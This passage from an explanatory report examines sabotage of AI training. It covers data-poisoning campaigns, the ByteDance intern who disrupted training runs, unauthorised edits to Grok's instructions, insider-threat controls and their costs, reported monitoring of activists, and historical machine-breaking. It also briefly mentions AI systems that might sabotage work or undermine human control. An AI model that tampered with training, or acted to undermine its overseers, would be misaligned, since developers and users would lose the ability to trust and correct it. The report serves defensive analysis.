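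Those companies would probably face some extra costs. If 5 per cent of a corpus were useless but harmless, a developer could make up for it by training about 5 per cent longer, which for Olmo 3 would have meant two and a half more days of pretraining. The known output of Poison Fountain and the tarpits is far too small to require even that. Companies might spend more on filtering, checking and licences, but much of that spending would also help them deal with spam and ordinary mistakes.

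Poisoned data could cause a longer delay if it ruined a large training run, or if a company discovered a serious fault just before release and had to retrain. But to slow the whole industry, a campaign would have to do this to several leading companies at about the same time, even though they collect different data and filter it differently. If only one company had to retrain, its customers could switch to a competitor.

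## Have insiders sabotaged AI training, and what moved them?

One insider, at the Chinese company ByteDance, has admitted interfering with AI training in 2024. Even his critics attribute the interference to a quarrel at work, not to opposition to AI. As of early December 2026, no public evidence confirms that anyone inside an AI company has sabotaged training for a cause.

An insider would still have an easier task than the campaigns of artists and website owners. Most outsiders struggle to meet the first two of the four conditions for sabotage to matter, which are having enough people and having access to the training data, but a single employee may meet both.

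The other two conditions still apply. The interference has to make a difference, and if the model gets worse, the saboteur's own colleagues will try to find out why. The company also has a list of everyone who worked on the run, so an insider is much easier to identify than an anonymous website owner.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance told its staff in a November 2024 notice that an intern in its commercial technology department had tampered with code in June and July of that year, disrupting a research project's model training. The company said he did it because he was angry about how the team allocated resources. Wang and Jin, in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, report that the company dismissed him in August and informed his university. Xu (2024), in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*, reports that it also notified two industry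 alliances against corporate fraud.

ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the claim was in line with the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power. Mo and Goh, reporting for Reuters, called it unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern for so much. According to company insiders cited in Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*, the intern kept denying responsibility and blaming another intern, so the company went to court to show how seriously it took the matter.

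Rumours on Chinese social media in October 2024 were much more dramatic, claiming that the attack had involved more than 8,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and had cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated" and said that the intern had not affected its online business, commercial projects or large models. The rumours still spread widely. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, attributed a loss of up to $10 million to social media posts, but the article's headline stated the $10 million as fact.

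ByteDance's own account may also be unreliable, because the company had a commercial reason to tell customers that the damage was small and a legal reason to tell the court that it was large. However, nobody has produced evidence for the claim about 8,000 chips.

The intern, Tian Keyu, gave a full account on a Chinese podcast in October 2026. He admitted stopping or stalling another intern's programs about five times over some ten days, but denied that he had wanted more computing power for himself. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, reports his explanation that a newcomer had been taking over other people's computing resources and shutting down their programs. Tian said he was not one of the victims but wanted to act because the team leader had not dealt with complaints. He called his motive "plain justice", and also said that his behaviour had been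 wrong, immature and impulsive.

This is hard to reconcile with what he is supposed to have said in 2024. Company insiders quoted in 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), a report from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, say he denied the attack and complained to the police that people were spreading false rumours about him. That is the other side's version, but if accurate, it makes his later account less credible.

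Former colleagues also dispute his account. In a document that began to circulate after the podcast, they said that the interference had lasted four months and affected two projects: an intern's research project that used about a hundred chips, and Goku, a video-generation project of strategic importance to the company. Journalists at 凤凰网科技 looked into three people who signed the document and found former ByteDance interns among them, including two joint first authors of Goku (*被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, 2026). The document is therefore probably genuine, but its signatories are hardly neutral, since some of them say that Tian damaged their work.

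The court's decision has not settled these disagreements. 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, reports that the trial court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance sought, and to forfeit his intern pay. The court treated his conduct as a breach of contract that fell short of a crime. Tian says he accepts the award. ByteDance has appealed, and the appeals court had not ruled by mid-October 2026.

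The date of the first ruling is unclear. Yang's article places it shortly before a paper by Tian won a prize at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in early December 2024. That seems unlikely, because the court had accepted the case only on 25 November. The prize led to speculation about whether the winner and the dismissed intern were the same person, as Jiang describes in *TikTok owner ByteDance wins outstanding research award at annual 'Olympics of AI'*. Tian denies later claims that he seized computing power to finish the paper.

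Tian's sabotage of training was not ideological. He and ByteDance disagree about whether he acted selfishly, but both say the dispute was about who could use the team's computers. Even by his own account, he was defending colleagues and had no objection to the technology. He has since founded a company that builds "world models" (AI systems that learn to simulate an environment) and raised nearly $30 million for it.

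The case is still useful evidence of what one junior person can do. An intern disrupted his team's training for somewhere between ten days and four months, without needing to recruit helpers or get material past a filter. But the lasting effect seems to have been small. ByteDance says the disruption harmed no products, and the Goku team finished its work, so the main losses were probably time and computing power.

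### Political changes to Grok

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were much more clearly political. In February 2025, users of its chatbot, Grok, found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking for approval, and xAI removed it.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The next day, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company said this had violated its policies, and it promised tighter review of changes to the instructions.

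Neither change affected training. Both altered the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, so xAI could undo them by editing some text.

It is also doubtful that either change was an act of resistance. The February instruction protected Musk, the company's owner, from criticism, and the May change concerned a subject on which he had often expressed strong views. An employee may have been trying to please him. xAI did not publicly name anyone responsible, and outsiders have only the company's word that the changes were unauthorised.

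The incidents make it more plausible that someone with access to an AI product would tamper with it for political reasons. But they provide little evidence about whether such a person could tamper with training undetected. Grok's users noticed the May change within hours because the chatbot raised the subject in conversations about other things.

### What usually moves insider saboteurs

Most documented cases of insider sabotage outside AI involve grievances. Davis Lu, a software developer, worked for more than a decade at Eaton, a power-management company. According to the US Department of Justice, he began to sabotage the company's systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and his access to them. In August 2019 his code caused crashes and stopped people from logging in. The following month, as the company was removing him, thousands of users around the world lost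 access.

A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and a judge sentenced him that August to four years in prison. Prosecutors put the company's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the defence argued they were much smaller. The case is better documented than ByteDance's because a criminal jury heard the evidence. It did not involve AI, but researchers had long before described people like Lu, a trusted technical employee who had lost status at work.

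Much of that research comes from CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Insider Threat Study* (2005), by CERT and the US Secret Service, examined 49 cases in which insiders sabotaged computer systems in important industries between 1996 and 2002. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 per cent of them. Most of the saboteurs acted after something had gone wrong for them at work, often a dismissal, and more than half had already left the organisation by then. The behaviour of about four in five had worried supervisors or colleagues beforehand.

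In *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (2008), the CERT researchers Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak used these cases to describe how a grievance can turn into sabotage. The process typically begins with a disappointed expectation, for example about pay, promotion, authority or the use of company resources. The employee becomes resentful and starts to behave badly. The employer may then punish the employee, which can add to the resentment, and a later event such as a demotion or dismissal may prompt the attack.

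Lu's case fits this description closely. ByteDance's account of its own case fits part of it, since people on an AI team might expect to have computing power and resent losing it. Leading AI companies never have as many chips as their researchers could use, so this grievance is probably more common there than in most workplaces.

The percentages make the warning signs look more useful than they are. The researchers studied only saboteurs, with no comparison group of equally unhappy employees who did nothing. Almost every large company has staff who feel badly treated, and very few of those staff damage its systems. The study also includes only discovered sabotage, so it may overrepresent people who were angry and careless.

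Someone acting for a cause might show none of these signs. An engineer who has come to believe that AI endangers humanity could have good performance reviews, a recent promotion and friendly relations with the whole team. The engineer might have openly expressed doubts about the company's work, but many conscientious employees do the same, and treating their doubts as a warning sign would discourage the criticism that a careful company needs.

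If investigators found that a saboteur had both an ideological motive and a grievance, the company would have an interest in emphasising the grievance.

### The basis for a "moderately likely" rating

In one of the few published estimates of the risk, Banerjee and Aarne rate insider threats, which include ideologically motivated staff, as "moderately likely". They rate terrorist organisations similarly and consider nation-states the most likely attackers.

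They argue that severe legal consequences deter insiders somewhat, but that legitimate access and detailed knowledge make a motivated insider's attack more likely to succeed. This is sensible, but it leaves out how many employees have such a motive. That number matters most for an estimate of ideological sabotage, because staff access makes no difference if nobody at a company wants to damage its models.

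Fear of prosecution probably restrains someone who is angry about a bonus more than someone who believes the company may cause a catastrophe. But a person with strong moral convictions may also strongly object to deceiving colleagues or harming users.

Banerjee and Aarne give more evidence for their rating of nation-states than for their rating of insiders. Nation-states have already attacked nuclear programmes and industrial control systems, but the passage cites no record of sabotage by insiders. Its historical examples are the corporate frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron, which support a separate concern that a chief executive might secretly make a powerful model loyal to himself. The rating for insiders covers both such an executive and an employee who wants to stop AI, though their aims are nearly opposite. It also covers spies and people with personal grudges.

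The report also does not assess some of the most relevant attacks, those meant to slow AI development by introducing faults into the systems used for training. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless call such attacks "quite plausible", especially during an intense race between the United States and China. The interference at ByteDance was closer to this than to planting a backdoor, and an employee who thought a model was dangerous might well prefer delaying it to corrupting it.

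Finally, "moderately likely" has no number or time period. It could mean one attempt across the whole industry in ten years, or one at each large company every year. The rating is a reasonable way to rank threats that deserve attention, but it is not a forecast of how often ideological sabotage will happen.

### The search for a confirmed case

Reese and colleagues looked at insider threats for the US intelligence programme on hidden triggers. The only case of training sabotage they cited was the one at ByteDance, and they noted that information about it was limited. Their other examples, involving Tesla, Google and Yahoo, were alleged thefts of secrets. Damaging a model usually brings the saboteur no money, whereas a thief can sell stolen code or take it to a new job.

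Poison Fountain says its members work at major AI companies, but it isn't a confirmed case of insider sabotage, because nobody has verified that claim and the project works through public websites.

Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, reported in October that the company had dismissed three people over alleged disclosures to an external AI safety group. This is the nearest recent case at a leading American company, though such disclosures are not sabotage. It illustrates why sabotage may be rare even among seriously worried employees, who can resign, organise their colleagues, speak to journalists or warn a regulator. Each of these can put pressure on a company without secretly making its product worse.

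Secrecy limits how much we can infer from the lack of confirmed cases. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but confirmed it publicly only in October, after posts had spread rumours about the case, which might otherwise have stayed private. A company that discovered ideological sabotage would have strong reasons to say nothing, since an announcement could alarm customers and investors and encourage imitators. Companies may also have missed some sabotage, because training runs fail for many reasons and a deliberate fault can look like an ordinary mistake.

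Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that companies detect half of all insider sabotage, and that one in five of the detected cases becomes public. Each incident then has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

If five incidents had taken place, the chance that none had become public would be

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59 per cent.

With 20 incidents, the chance of having no public cases would fall to about 12 per cent. On these assumptions, a lack of public cases would be unsurprising if there had been a few incidents, but would be evidence against dozens. We are even less likely to see a confirmed ideological case, because investigators would also have to establish the motive. At ByteDance, the people involved were still arguing about the motive two years later.

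The inference is stronger for large attacks. If an insider ruined a frontier training run or delayed a major release by months, hundreds of employees would probably know, along with suppliers and investors, and it would be hard to keep them all quiet. Some ideological saboteurs would also want the public to know, because publicity is part of a protest. Someone who only wanted to slow the work down would have good reason to stay silent, and outsiders are least likely to hear about sabotage that causes a minor, unexplained delay.

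## How do AI companies guard against their own staff, and what does it cost?

AI companies guard against their own staff mainly by limiting what any one person can change, keeping records of changes and watching for unusual behaviour. These measures make sabotage harder to commit and easier to trace, but they slow research. Trying to predict which employees will turn against the company is much less fair, because almost everyone it suspects will be innocent.

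### What an insider-threat programme does

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, first published a guide to insider-threat programmes in 2020 and revised it on 9 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new version has more on remote work, people who use AI to deceive, and employees who leave on bad terms. Departures matter because many saboteurs, including most of those in the CERT study, attack after leaving. CISA also wants these programmes to prevent violence.

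In January 2026 CISA published separate advice on who should run a programme. Inside Privacy describes a team that combines physical security, cybersecurity and staff awareness. Mixing specialists helps because a computer log may show that an engineer changed a file at midnight, while her manager may know he had asked her to fix it before morning.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US government's official definitions of insider risk cover people who do harm by accident and people who believe they are doing right. They would therefore include an engineer who deleted a dataset by mistake and one who corrupted a model to protect humanity. Mistakes are presumably far more common than sabotage, which helps to justify controls that would be hard to defend if they only stopped rare saboteurs.

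*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) divides the risk into means, motive and opportunity. Companies have most control over opportunity, and they usually start by giving people only the access their jobs require. Someone who grades web pages for quality needs to read training data but doesn't need to alter the training code. An engineer who writes that code doesn't need permission to replace a finished model. Delaney and colleagues suggest telling regulators how many people have each level of access, which is a good test of whether access is really limited.

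A second safeguard is to require another person's approval before a change takes effect. Most software companies already review code this way. Training data is harder to review because nobody can read a billion documents, but a reviewer can check who supplied a new batch, what it is for and whether a sample matches its description. For a finished model, the reviewer can confirm that customers will get the version the testers examined. However, a busy reviewer may approve a change after barely looking at it.

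Companies also need reliable records. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can secretly alter, and records of which data a developer used and where it came from. Logs help colleagues find and reverse a harmful change, though they don't prevent one. They can also clear an innocent person. At ByteDance, where the accused intern reportedly blamed another, a trustworthy record could have shown who was responsible.

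Supporting troubled staff addresses the motive for sabotage. CISA's 2020 guide, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, recommends engaging with people who seem to be "on the path to a hostile, negligent, or damaging act". A manager might offer counselling, settle a quarrel or move someone to different work. If the person can change training data, code or a finished model, the company may want to suspend that access temporarily. It should do so tactfully, since the person may see it as punishment.

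A fair process for handling concerns can also prevent sabotage. If Tian Keyu's account of ignored complaints at ByteDance is true, someone with the authority to settle them might have prevented the whole affair. An engineer who thinks a dataset is unsafe or a model is not ready for release likewise needs to be able to report it to someone who can investigate and will explain the decision.

These programmes now also have to deal with AI agents that write code and prepare data inside the companies. Pistillo and colleagues note that governments wrote most of their insider-risk rules for people, so the rules may not cover a model that misuses its access. Delaney and colleagues add that staff may work with versions of a model that lack the usual safety filters, which would make a malicious employee more capable. The controls don't need to change much. Companies can limit an agent's access, require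 a person's approval, and log which employee gave it the task.

### Theft and tampering

Much of the early work on security at AI companies was about theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at RAND, an American research institute, asked how a company could stop someone from stealing a frontier model's weights. They defined five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the last.

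| RAND security level | Attacker the company should probably be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, in their top-priority operations |

Insiders are at level 3, above ordinary professional hackers. The levels gave companies and governments a common vocabulary. Google DeepMind, for example, referred to them in its 2025 safety framework when recommending how much protection models with different dangerous abilities should have.

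A company could reach a high level on this scale and still be open to sabotage. Security specialists distinguish keeping information secret (confidentiality) from keeping it free of unauthorised changes (integrity). Banerjee and Aarne say that RAND's report partly addresses confidentiality for AI, but that integrity has no equivalent framework with its own security levels and practical guidance. They want NIST to write voluntary guidance to fill the gap.

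Limiting how much data can leave the company is a strong defence against theft, because a thief has to copy out the model's weights, which are a very large file. It does nothing against a saboteur, who changes something inside the company and leaves it there. A thief also only needs to read the weights, whereas a saboteur has to be able to alter them or something that shapes them, such as the training data, the code or the tests.

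Digital fingerprints can help protect models as well as public image datasets. A company can take a fingerprint of a finished model and use it later to check that nobody has altered the copy customers receive. But if somebody corrupted the training data, the damaged model would still pass the check.

Keeping a dataset secret can conflict with protecting it from errors and tampering. Limiting access to a few people makes leaks less likely, but it leaves fewer people to spot problems. A company can reduce the conflict by letting more people read the data than change it, although each extra reader is another person who might leak it.

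### What the companies publish

Delaney and colleagues describe laws in California and New York that require frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The laws set no minimum standard for the plan, and they would probably not cover an employee who only made a chatbot worse at programming, because that is not a catastrophe. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses insiders more directly, because its signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to protect against insider threats.

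The three companies' safety frameworks discuss sabotage by AI systems more than sabotage by staff. In their April 2026 survey, Delaney and colleagues cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated February 2026, for its treatment of AI systems that might commit sabotage on their own initiative, and Google DeepMind's framework for its measures against a model that undermines human control. The only passage they quote that plainly includes people inside the company is from OpenAI, which wrote that its safeguards must be "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external) and model misalignment risks".

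OpenAI's sentence describes a broad aim without specifying which employees the safeguards could stop. Anthropic was more specific when it revised its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. It committed to protecting its model weights from "basic" insiders, people without access to the systems that process the weights. It left out "sophisticated" insiders, who had such access or could request it, and insiders working for a foreign state.

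The exclusion covered the employees best placed to do harm, so anyone who took "protected against insiders" to mean "protected against all staff" would have been badly misled. But the standard was about theft, and Anthropic may still have had other controls on the excluded group. Stating the exclusion was also more informative than making a general promise, because it showed outsiders roughly where the company thought its protection ended. Version 3.0 has since replaced the policy that contained the standard.

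Delaney and colleagues say their recommendations on insider threats go further than current industry practice. They want companies to report how they vet staff, how often people break security rules, and what their insider-risk programmes find. They recommend giving this information to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public account of the safeguards could help a malicious employee evade them.

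That is a good reason to keep the details private, but it applies less to some totals. A company could publish how many employees it investigated in a year, how many it cleared and how many of those had recently raised a safety concern, without telling a saboteur anything useful. Staff and outsiders would then have some way to see whether the programme was fair.

### Why most suspects would be innocent

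Suppose that a company has 5,000 staff, one of whom is a saboteur. It uses a test that always detects saboteurs and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of innocent people. The number of innocent people it accuses is

4,999 × 0.01 ≈ 50.

The test therefore flags about 51 people, and the chance that any one of them is the saboteur is about 2 per cent. Although its error rate is only 1 per cent, the test is wrong about 50 of the 51 people it flags, because innocent employees far outnumber guilty ones. If the company has no saboteur, which may well be the usual situation, everyone it flags is innocent.

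The warning signs in real cases are much less reliable than this imaginary test. In the CERT study, four in five saboteurs had worried people at work beforehand. If 5 per cent of innocent employees also worry their colleagues at some point (an invented figure, but not an extreme one), that would be about 250 people in a company of 5,000. If the company had one saboteur, an employee who had worried colleagues would have roughly a 1 in 300 chance of being that person.

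Repeating a test makes matters worse. If the company ran the 1 per cent test every month, and its errors fell on different people at random, each innocent employee would have about an 11 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year:

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114

That comes to about 570 people. In practice, the same people would probably be wrongly suspected again and again, such as those who work odd hours or handle unusual files. Fewer people would come under suspicion, but the repetition would make it much more distressing for them.

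A second test helps if it measures something different. An independent check that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the 50 remaining innocent people would leave about five. Two tests that both measured discontent would help much less, because unhappy but honest people would tend to fail both.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the company responds and what set off the alarm. If fifty employees are wrongly flagged, short, private conversations about workload might even do some good, but suspending them all would be a disaster. If the alert is for altering a training file without approval, a colleague can often explain the change in a few minutes. It is hard to see how an innocent employee could disprove an alert for seeming hostile to the company, because it concerns their character rather than a particular event.

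### What the controls cost

The most obvious burden of reviewing changes is the time it takes. If 500 researchers each made four changes a week and a colleague spent 15 minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take 500 hours a week. That is about the work of 12 or 13 full-time people, or 2.5 per cent of the group. A company could spare that time, and would recover some of it because reviewers also catch honest mistakes.

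Waiting for approval can cost more than the review itself. At the $2 per chip-hour that the Olmo 3 team assumed, leaving 1,024 chips idle for four hours while someone finds an approver would cost about $8,000. For a run with 100,000 chips, the same delay would cost $800,000. A company could let engineers make urgent repairs immediately and review them afterwards, but this would allow one person to act alone for a few hours.

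Limits on access can also hinder research, though this effect is harder to measure. Researchers often solve problems by looking at parts of the system outside their own work, and someone who has to request permission each time may stop looking. Companies racing to release the next model will be tempted to relax their controls for this reason, probably most of all shortly before a release, when a mistake or sabotage could do the most damage.

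Monitoring can also damage trust. Few engineers mind logs of changes to a training run, since they use these logs themselves to find faults. They may object if the company reads their private messages or scores their mood. If they think the company suspects them, some will leave and others will become the resentful employees the programme was meant to help.

Discouraging dissent is perhaps the most serious harm these safeguards can do in this industry, because many people join AI companies partly out of concern about what AI could do. An employee who argues that a model is unsafe, criticises the company's leaders or asks to see another team's test results is behaving as a conscientious researcher should, but a crude monitoring system might classify this as disloyalty. Employees who learn that raising concerns attracts the security department's attention will raise fewer.

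In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees over alleged disclosures to an external AI safety group. A company is entitled to protect confidential information, and its staff can't each decide for themselves what to share. But other employees may also take the dismissals as a warning against talking to safety researchers at all. Whistleblower law protects some disclosures, but employees who are frightened and unsure of the rules may not make even those.

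### Anthropic and the monitoring of activists

In September 2026, journalists reported that Anthropic was also watching people outside the company. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026), a Cybernews article, reported on an investigation that The American Prospect had published the day before. The Cybernews headline described a system still in development, but the article's summary described one that already tracks activism.

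The firmest evidence is a job advertisement from August. According to The American Prospect, Anthropic offered $180,000 to $230,000 for an intelligence specialist to track and investigate threats including "geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism, nation-state targeting of the AI sector". The work would include searching publicly available sources. The advertisement shows that Anthropic wanted its security staff to track activism, but one advertised job is not evidence of a working surveillance system.

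Boguslaw (2026), in *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, says that the investigation also drew on interviews with senior security officials at the company. By his account, Anthropic monitors activists near its executives and protests near its buildings, and tries to predict incidents. In some cases, he writes, this means reporting people to the police before they have committed a crime. He calls this a "pre-crime" approach, a term the advertisement does not use.

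Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, so its job advertisement is the closest thing to a company account. The advertisement describes the job as a way to keep employees ahead of changing threats. That purpose is reasonable, since a company that ignored threats to its staff would be negligent. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune in April that opposition to AI was beginning to turn violent, and the attack on Microsoft's data-centre site followed in July.

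The objection to listing activism alongside terrorism and crime is that most activism is lawful, and someone who stands outside an office with a placard has done nothing that calls for an investigation. The problem of false alarms is also worse outside the company, because AI has many more critics than any one developer has employees, and very few of those critics are dangerous. An innocent activist who comes under suspicion may also face the police, rather than the awkward meeting an employee might face. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes a legal expert who warned that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel more pressure to give the police too many names, knowing that some of those people shouldn't be targets.

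The reported monitoring concerns people and buildings, and nothing in these accounts connects it with data poisoning. It would be of little use against poisoning, because a company needs to find corrupted text to keep it out of its models but usually doesn't need to know who wrote it. A developer can read public posts about poisoning tools, as Zhang and colleagues recommended, and block the websites concerned without compiling a file on anybody.

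### Listening to staff and watching them

Monitoring is most justified where a single action could do great damage and go unnoticed for months. An employee who has decided to sabotage a model will not disclose the plan through an official channel, however welcoming it is. Records of changes to data, code and weights can expose the sabotage without anyone having to guess what the employee believes.

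Open channels for raising concerns can help before anyone has decided to do harm. Most worried employees want the company to change something, and sabotage is a risky and unreliable way to get it. If they can get an answer from someone senior without damaging their careers, they have less reason to consider anything worse. Open channels also bring in information that logs don't contain, such as a colleague's threats or a manager's habit of ignoring complaints. If a report turns out to be mistaken, the company has lost an hour or two and nobody has had to be treated as a suspect.

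The value of an internal reporting channel depends on how the company treats the people who use it. In 2024 Anthropic promised its staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protection from retaliation. The promise helps employees who think the company is breaking its own rules, but it is less useful to those who think the rules are too weak or that nobody should build the technology at all, because an internal process is unlikely to end with the company agreeing to close.

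Such an employee can still resign, and a sensible company would make that easy by letting them keep the pay they have earned and criticise the company afterwards. A few committed opponents might prefer to stay. To guard against them, a company has to rely on limited access, second approvals and good records. It can apply these equally to all staff, including the most senior and enthusiastic, without asking what anyone thinks of AI.

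## What did earlier sabotage movements achieve?

Sabotage has sometimes delayed a technology or won better terms for the people the technology threatened, but it has rarely stopped one. It is hard to say how much any sabotage campaign achieved, because lawful protest, regulation and markets usually affected the same technology at the same time.

The table compares five movements. Its figures for England come from the historian Eric Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952), Carl Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, and an economic study, *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020).

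| Movement | Aim | Scale | State response | Effect on the technology | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–16 | Better pay, fewer untrained workers, removal of certain machines | Raids across the Midlands and northern England | 12,000 troops; death penalty for frame-breaking | Local delays at most | Strong local sympathy from the start |
| Swing riots, 1830 | Higher wages and poor relief, no threshing machines | Over 3,000 incidents; 514 machines attacked in six months | 19 executions, 505 people transported | Slow return of threshing machines | Sympathy even from some farmers |
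| CLODO, 1980–83 | Resistance to computers as tools of control | A handful of attacks, mostly around Toulouse | Police investigation, no known convictions | None visible | No clear effect |
| Destruction of GM crop trials, from the late 1990s | No genetically modified crops in Europe | Dozens of trials | Prosecutions, some acquittals, limits on the crops | Very little commercial growing | Already sceptical |
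| Campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, 1999–2014 | Closure of the company | Several countries | State banking and insurance, new laws, long prison terms | Company survived | Some open backlash |

### The Luddites

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. The stocking frames they smashed in the Midlands were a type that knitters had used for about 200 years, although people now call anyone who fears new technology a Luddite. According to Griffin, the knitters objected to low pay, to employers who hired people without an apprenticeship, and to wide frames that produced cheap, inferior goods. When they attacked an employer's house at Bulwell in November 1811, they destroyed all his wide frames and left the standard ones alone.

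Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". The knitters worked in scattered villages, often on frames they rented from their employers, so strikes were hard to organise and employers could easily replace anyone who stopped work. Breaking the frames stopped replacements from working too. Other trades had used the method with some success. In the 1740s, miners in Northumberland burned pit-head machinery during riots that won them a sizeable pay rise. The threat of such attacks could also restrain employers. In 1829 a colliery manager told a House of Lords committee that mine owners in the north-east could not safely cut wages, because the miners might destroy the mines.

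The Luddites won less. In March 1811 a public meeting in Nottingham condemned the attacks but agreed to restore the old rates of pay, which brought a few weeks of relative calm. Later agreements broke down because some employers ignored them. In Yorkshire, the Luddites attacked frames that replaced skilled cloth finishers. Within a fortnight in the spring of 1812, most frames outside the largest mills were out of use. That left the larger mills, which the owners could defend. Soldiers helped beat off an attack on Rawfolds mill, and two Luddites died. Some of the others decided to kill the mill owners instead, and murdered one.

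Griffin attributes the end of organised machine-breaking in the clothing trades to harsh repression and to the attackers' failure to undermine factories that already relied heavily on machines. A campaign in Wiltshire had been more successful, perhaps because it came earlier. Cloth workers there attacked mills in 1802, and petitioners complained in 1816 that the machines those workers had opposed, which had been absent from the town of Trowbridge during the war, were now increasing daily.

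The Luddites had much local support. Hobsbawm notes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite, although many small employers must have known who had broken their frames. But this is poor evidence that sabotage wins people over, since many of these people already disliked the large manufacturers.

### Did the Swing rioters hold back the threshing machine?

The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830, when farm labourers destroyed threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. They were named after "Swing", the signature on many of the threatening letters to farmers. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much.

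Caprettini and Voth tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They searched 60 regional newspapers and farming surveys for mentions of the machines and matched these with riot records from 9,674 parishes. Parishes with a recorded machine had a 26.1 per cent chance of a riot, compared with 13.6 per cent elsewhere.

That difference could be misleading, for example if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. The researchers also used soil type to predict where machines would be, because soil affected how much wheat a parish grew, and wheat was the only crop that the early machines could thresh profitably. This method also linked machines to riots, but it implied more than six extra incidents per machine, compared with about 0.4 in the simple comparison. Because the two estimates differ so much, the study is better evidence that machines caused unrest than of how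 much they caused.

The rioters clearly knew they were losing work to threshing machines. Hobsbawm wrote in 1952 that the labourers soon lost their wage increases but that the machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". He considered this perhaps the most effective machine-breaking of all, and repeated the claim in *Captain Swing* (1969), a history of the riots co-written with George Rudé.

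Griffin supports a weaker version of the claim. He says that threshing machines did return to general use in many districts, but not until the start of the 1840s, a delay of about ten years.

It is harder to say how much of the delay was due to the riots. Fear probably accounts for some of it, because in the months and years that followed, arsonists attacked farmers who repaired or replaced their machines. But many farmers had never been very attached to the machines. An official in Wiltshire reported that where machines were still intact, farmers were putting them out for rioters to destroy. Several magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, told the magistrates to protect property. Hobsbawm himself thought it impossible to tell how much of the success was due to the labourers and how much to their employers.

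Farmers also had economic reasons to hesitate. The radical journalist William Cobbett argued in 1831 that the machines were unprofitable, and that farmers would do better to employ men who were otherwise doing useless work on half-empty stomachs. A convincing test of the claim would compare parishes that rioters reached with similar parishes they missed, and count the machines in each throughout the 1830s. Caprettini and Voth cannot make this comparison because their data stop in July 1830.

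The most likely explanation is that the riots made a doubtful investment look worse. If so, the example is less encouraging for opponents of a product that already earns its owners a lot of money, because those owners have much more reason to repair the damage and pay for guards.

Courts across the country punished the rioters severely. They heard 1,976 cases, sent 644 people to prison and transported 505 to a penal colony in what is now Tasmania. That is almost one person transported for every machine attacked in the second half of 1830, although the courts were also punishing arson and riot. But the first machine-breakers in Kent had received only four days in jail, and labourers elsewhere took this as a sign that the men had been right.

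### Computer sites in France

CLODO, a French group whose name stood for a committee to liquidate or subvert computers, burned and bombed computer offices between 1980 and 1983. Its targets included Philips, CII-Honeywell-Bull, Sperry and a government computer centre in Toulouse. It accused the authorities and large companies of using computers to keep files on people and control them. Its members said they worked in data processing, but police never publicly identified any of them, so nobody has confirmed this. Poison Fountain makes a very similar claim about its members' jobs.

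The attacks had no visible effect on French computing. In 1982 the state began launching Minitel nationwide, and millions of people came to use its home terminals. The attackers destroyed individual machines, which manufacturers could replace.

Lawful publicity had already achieved more on the same issue. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a government plan, called SAFARI, to link files on citizens across departments. The government dropped the plan after a public outcry. In 1978, two years before CLODO's first attack, parliament passed a data-protection law and created a regulator to enforce it.

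### Genetically modified crops

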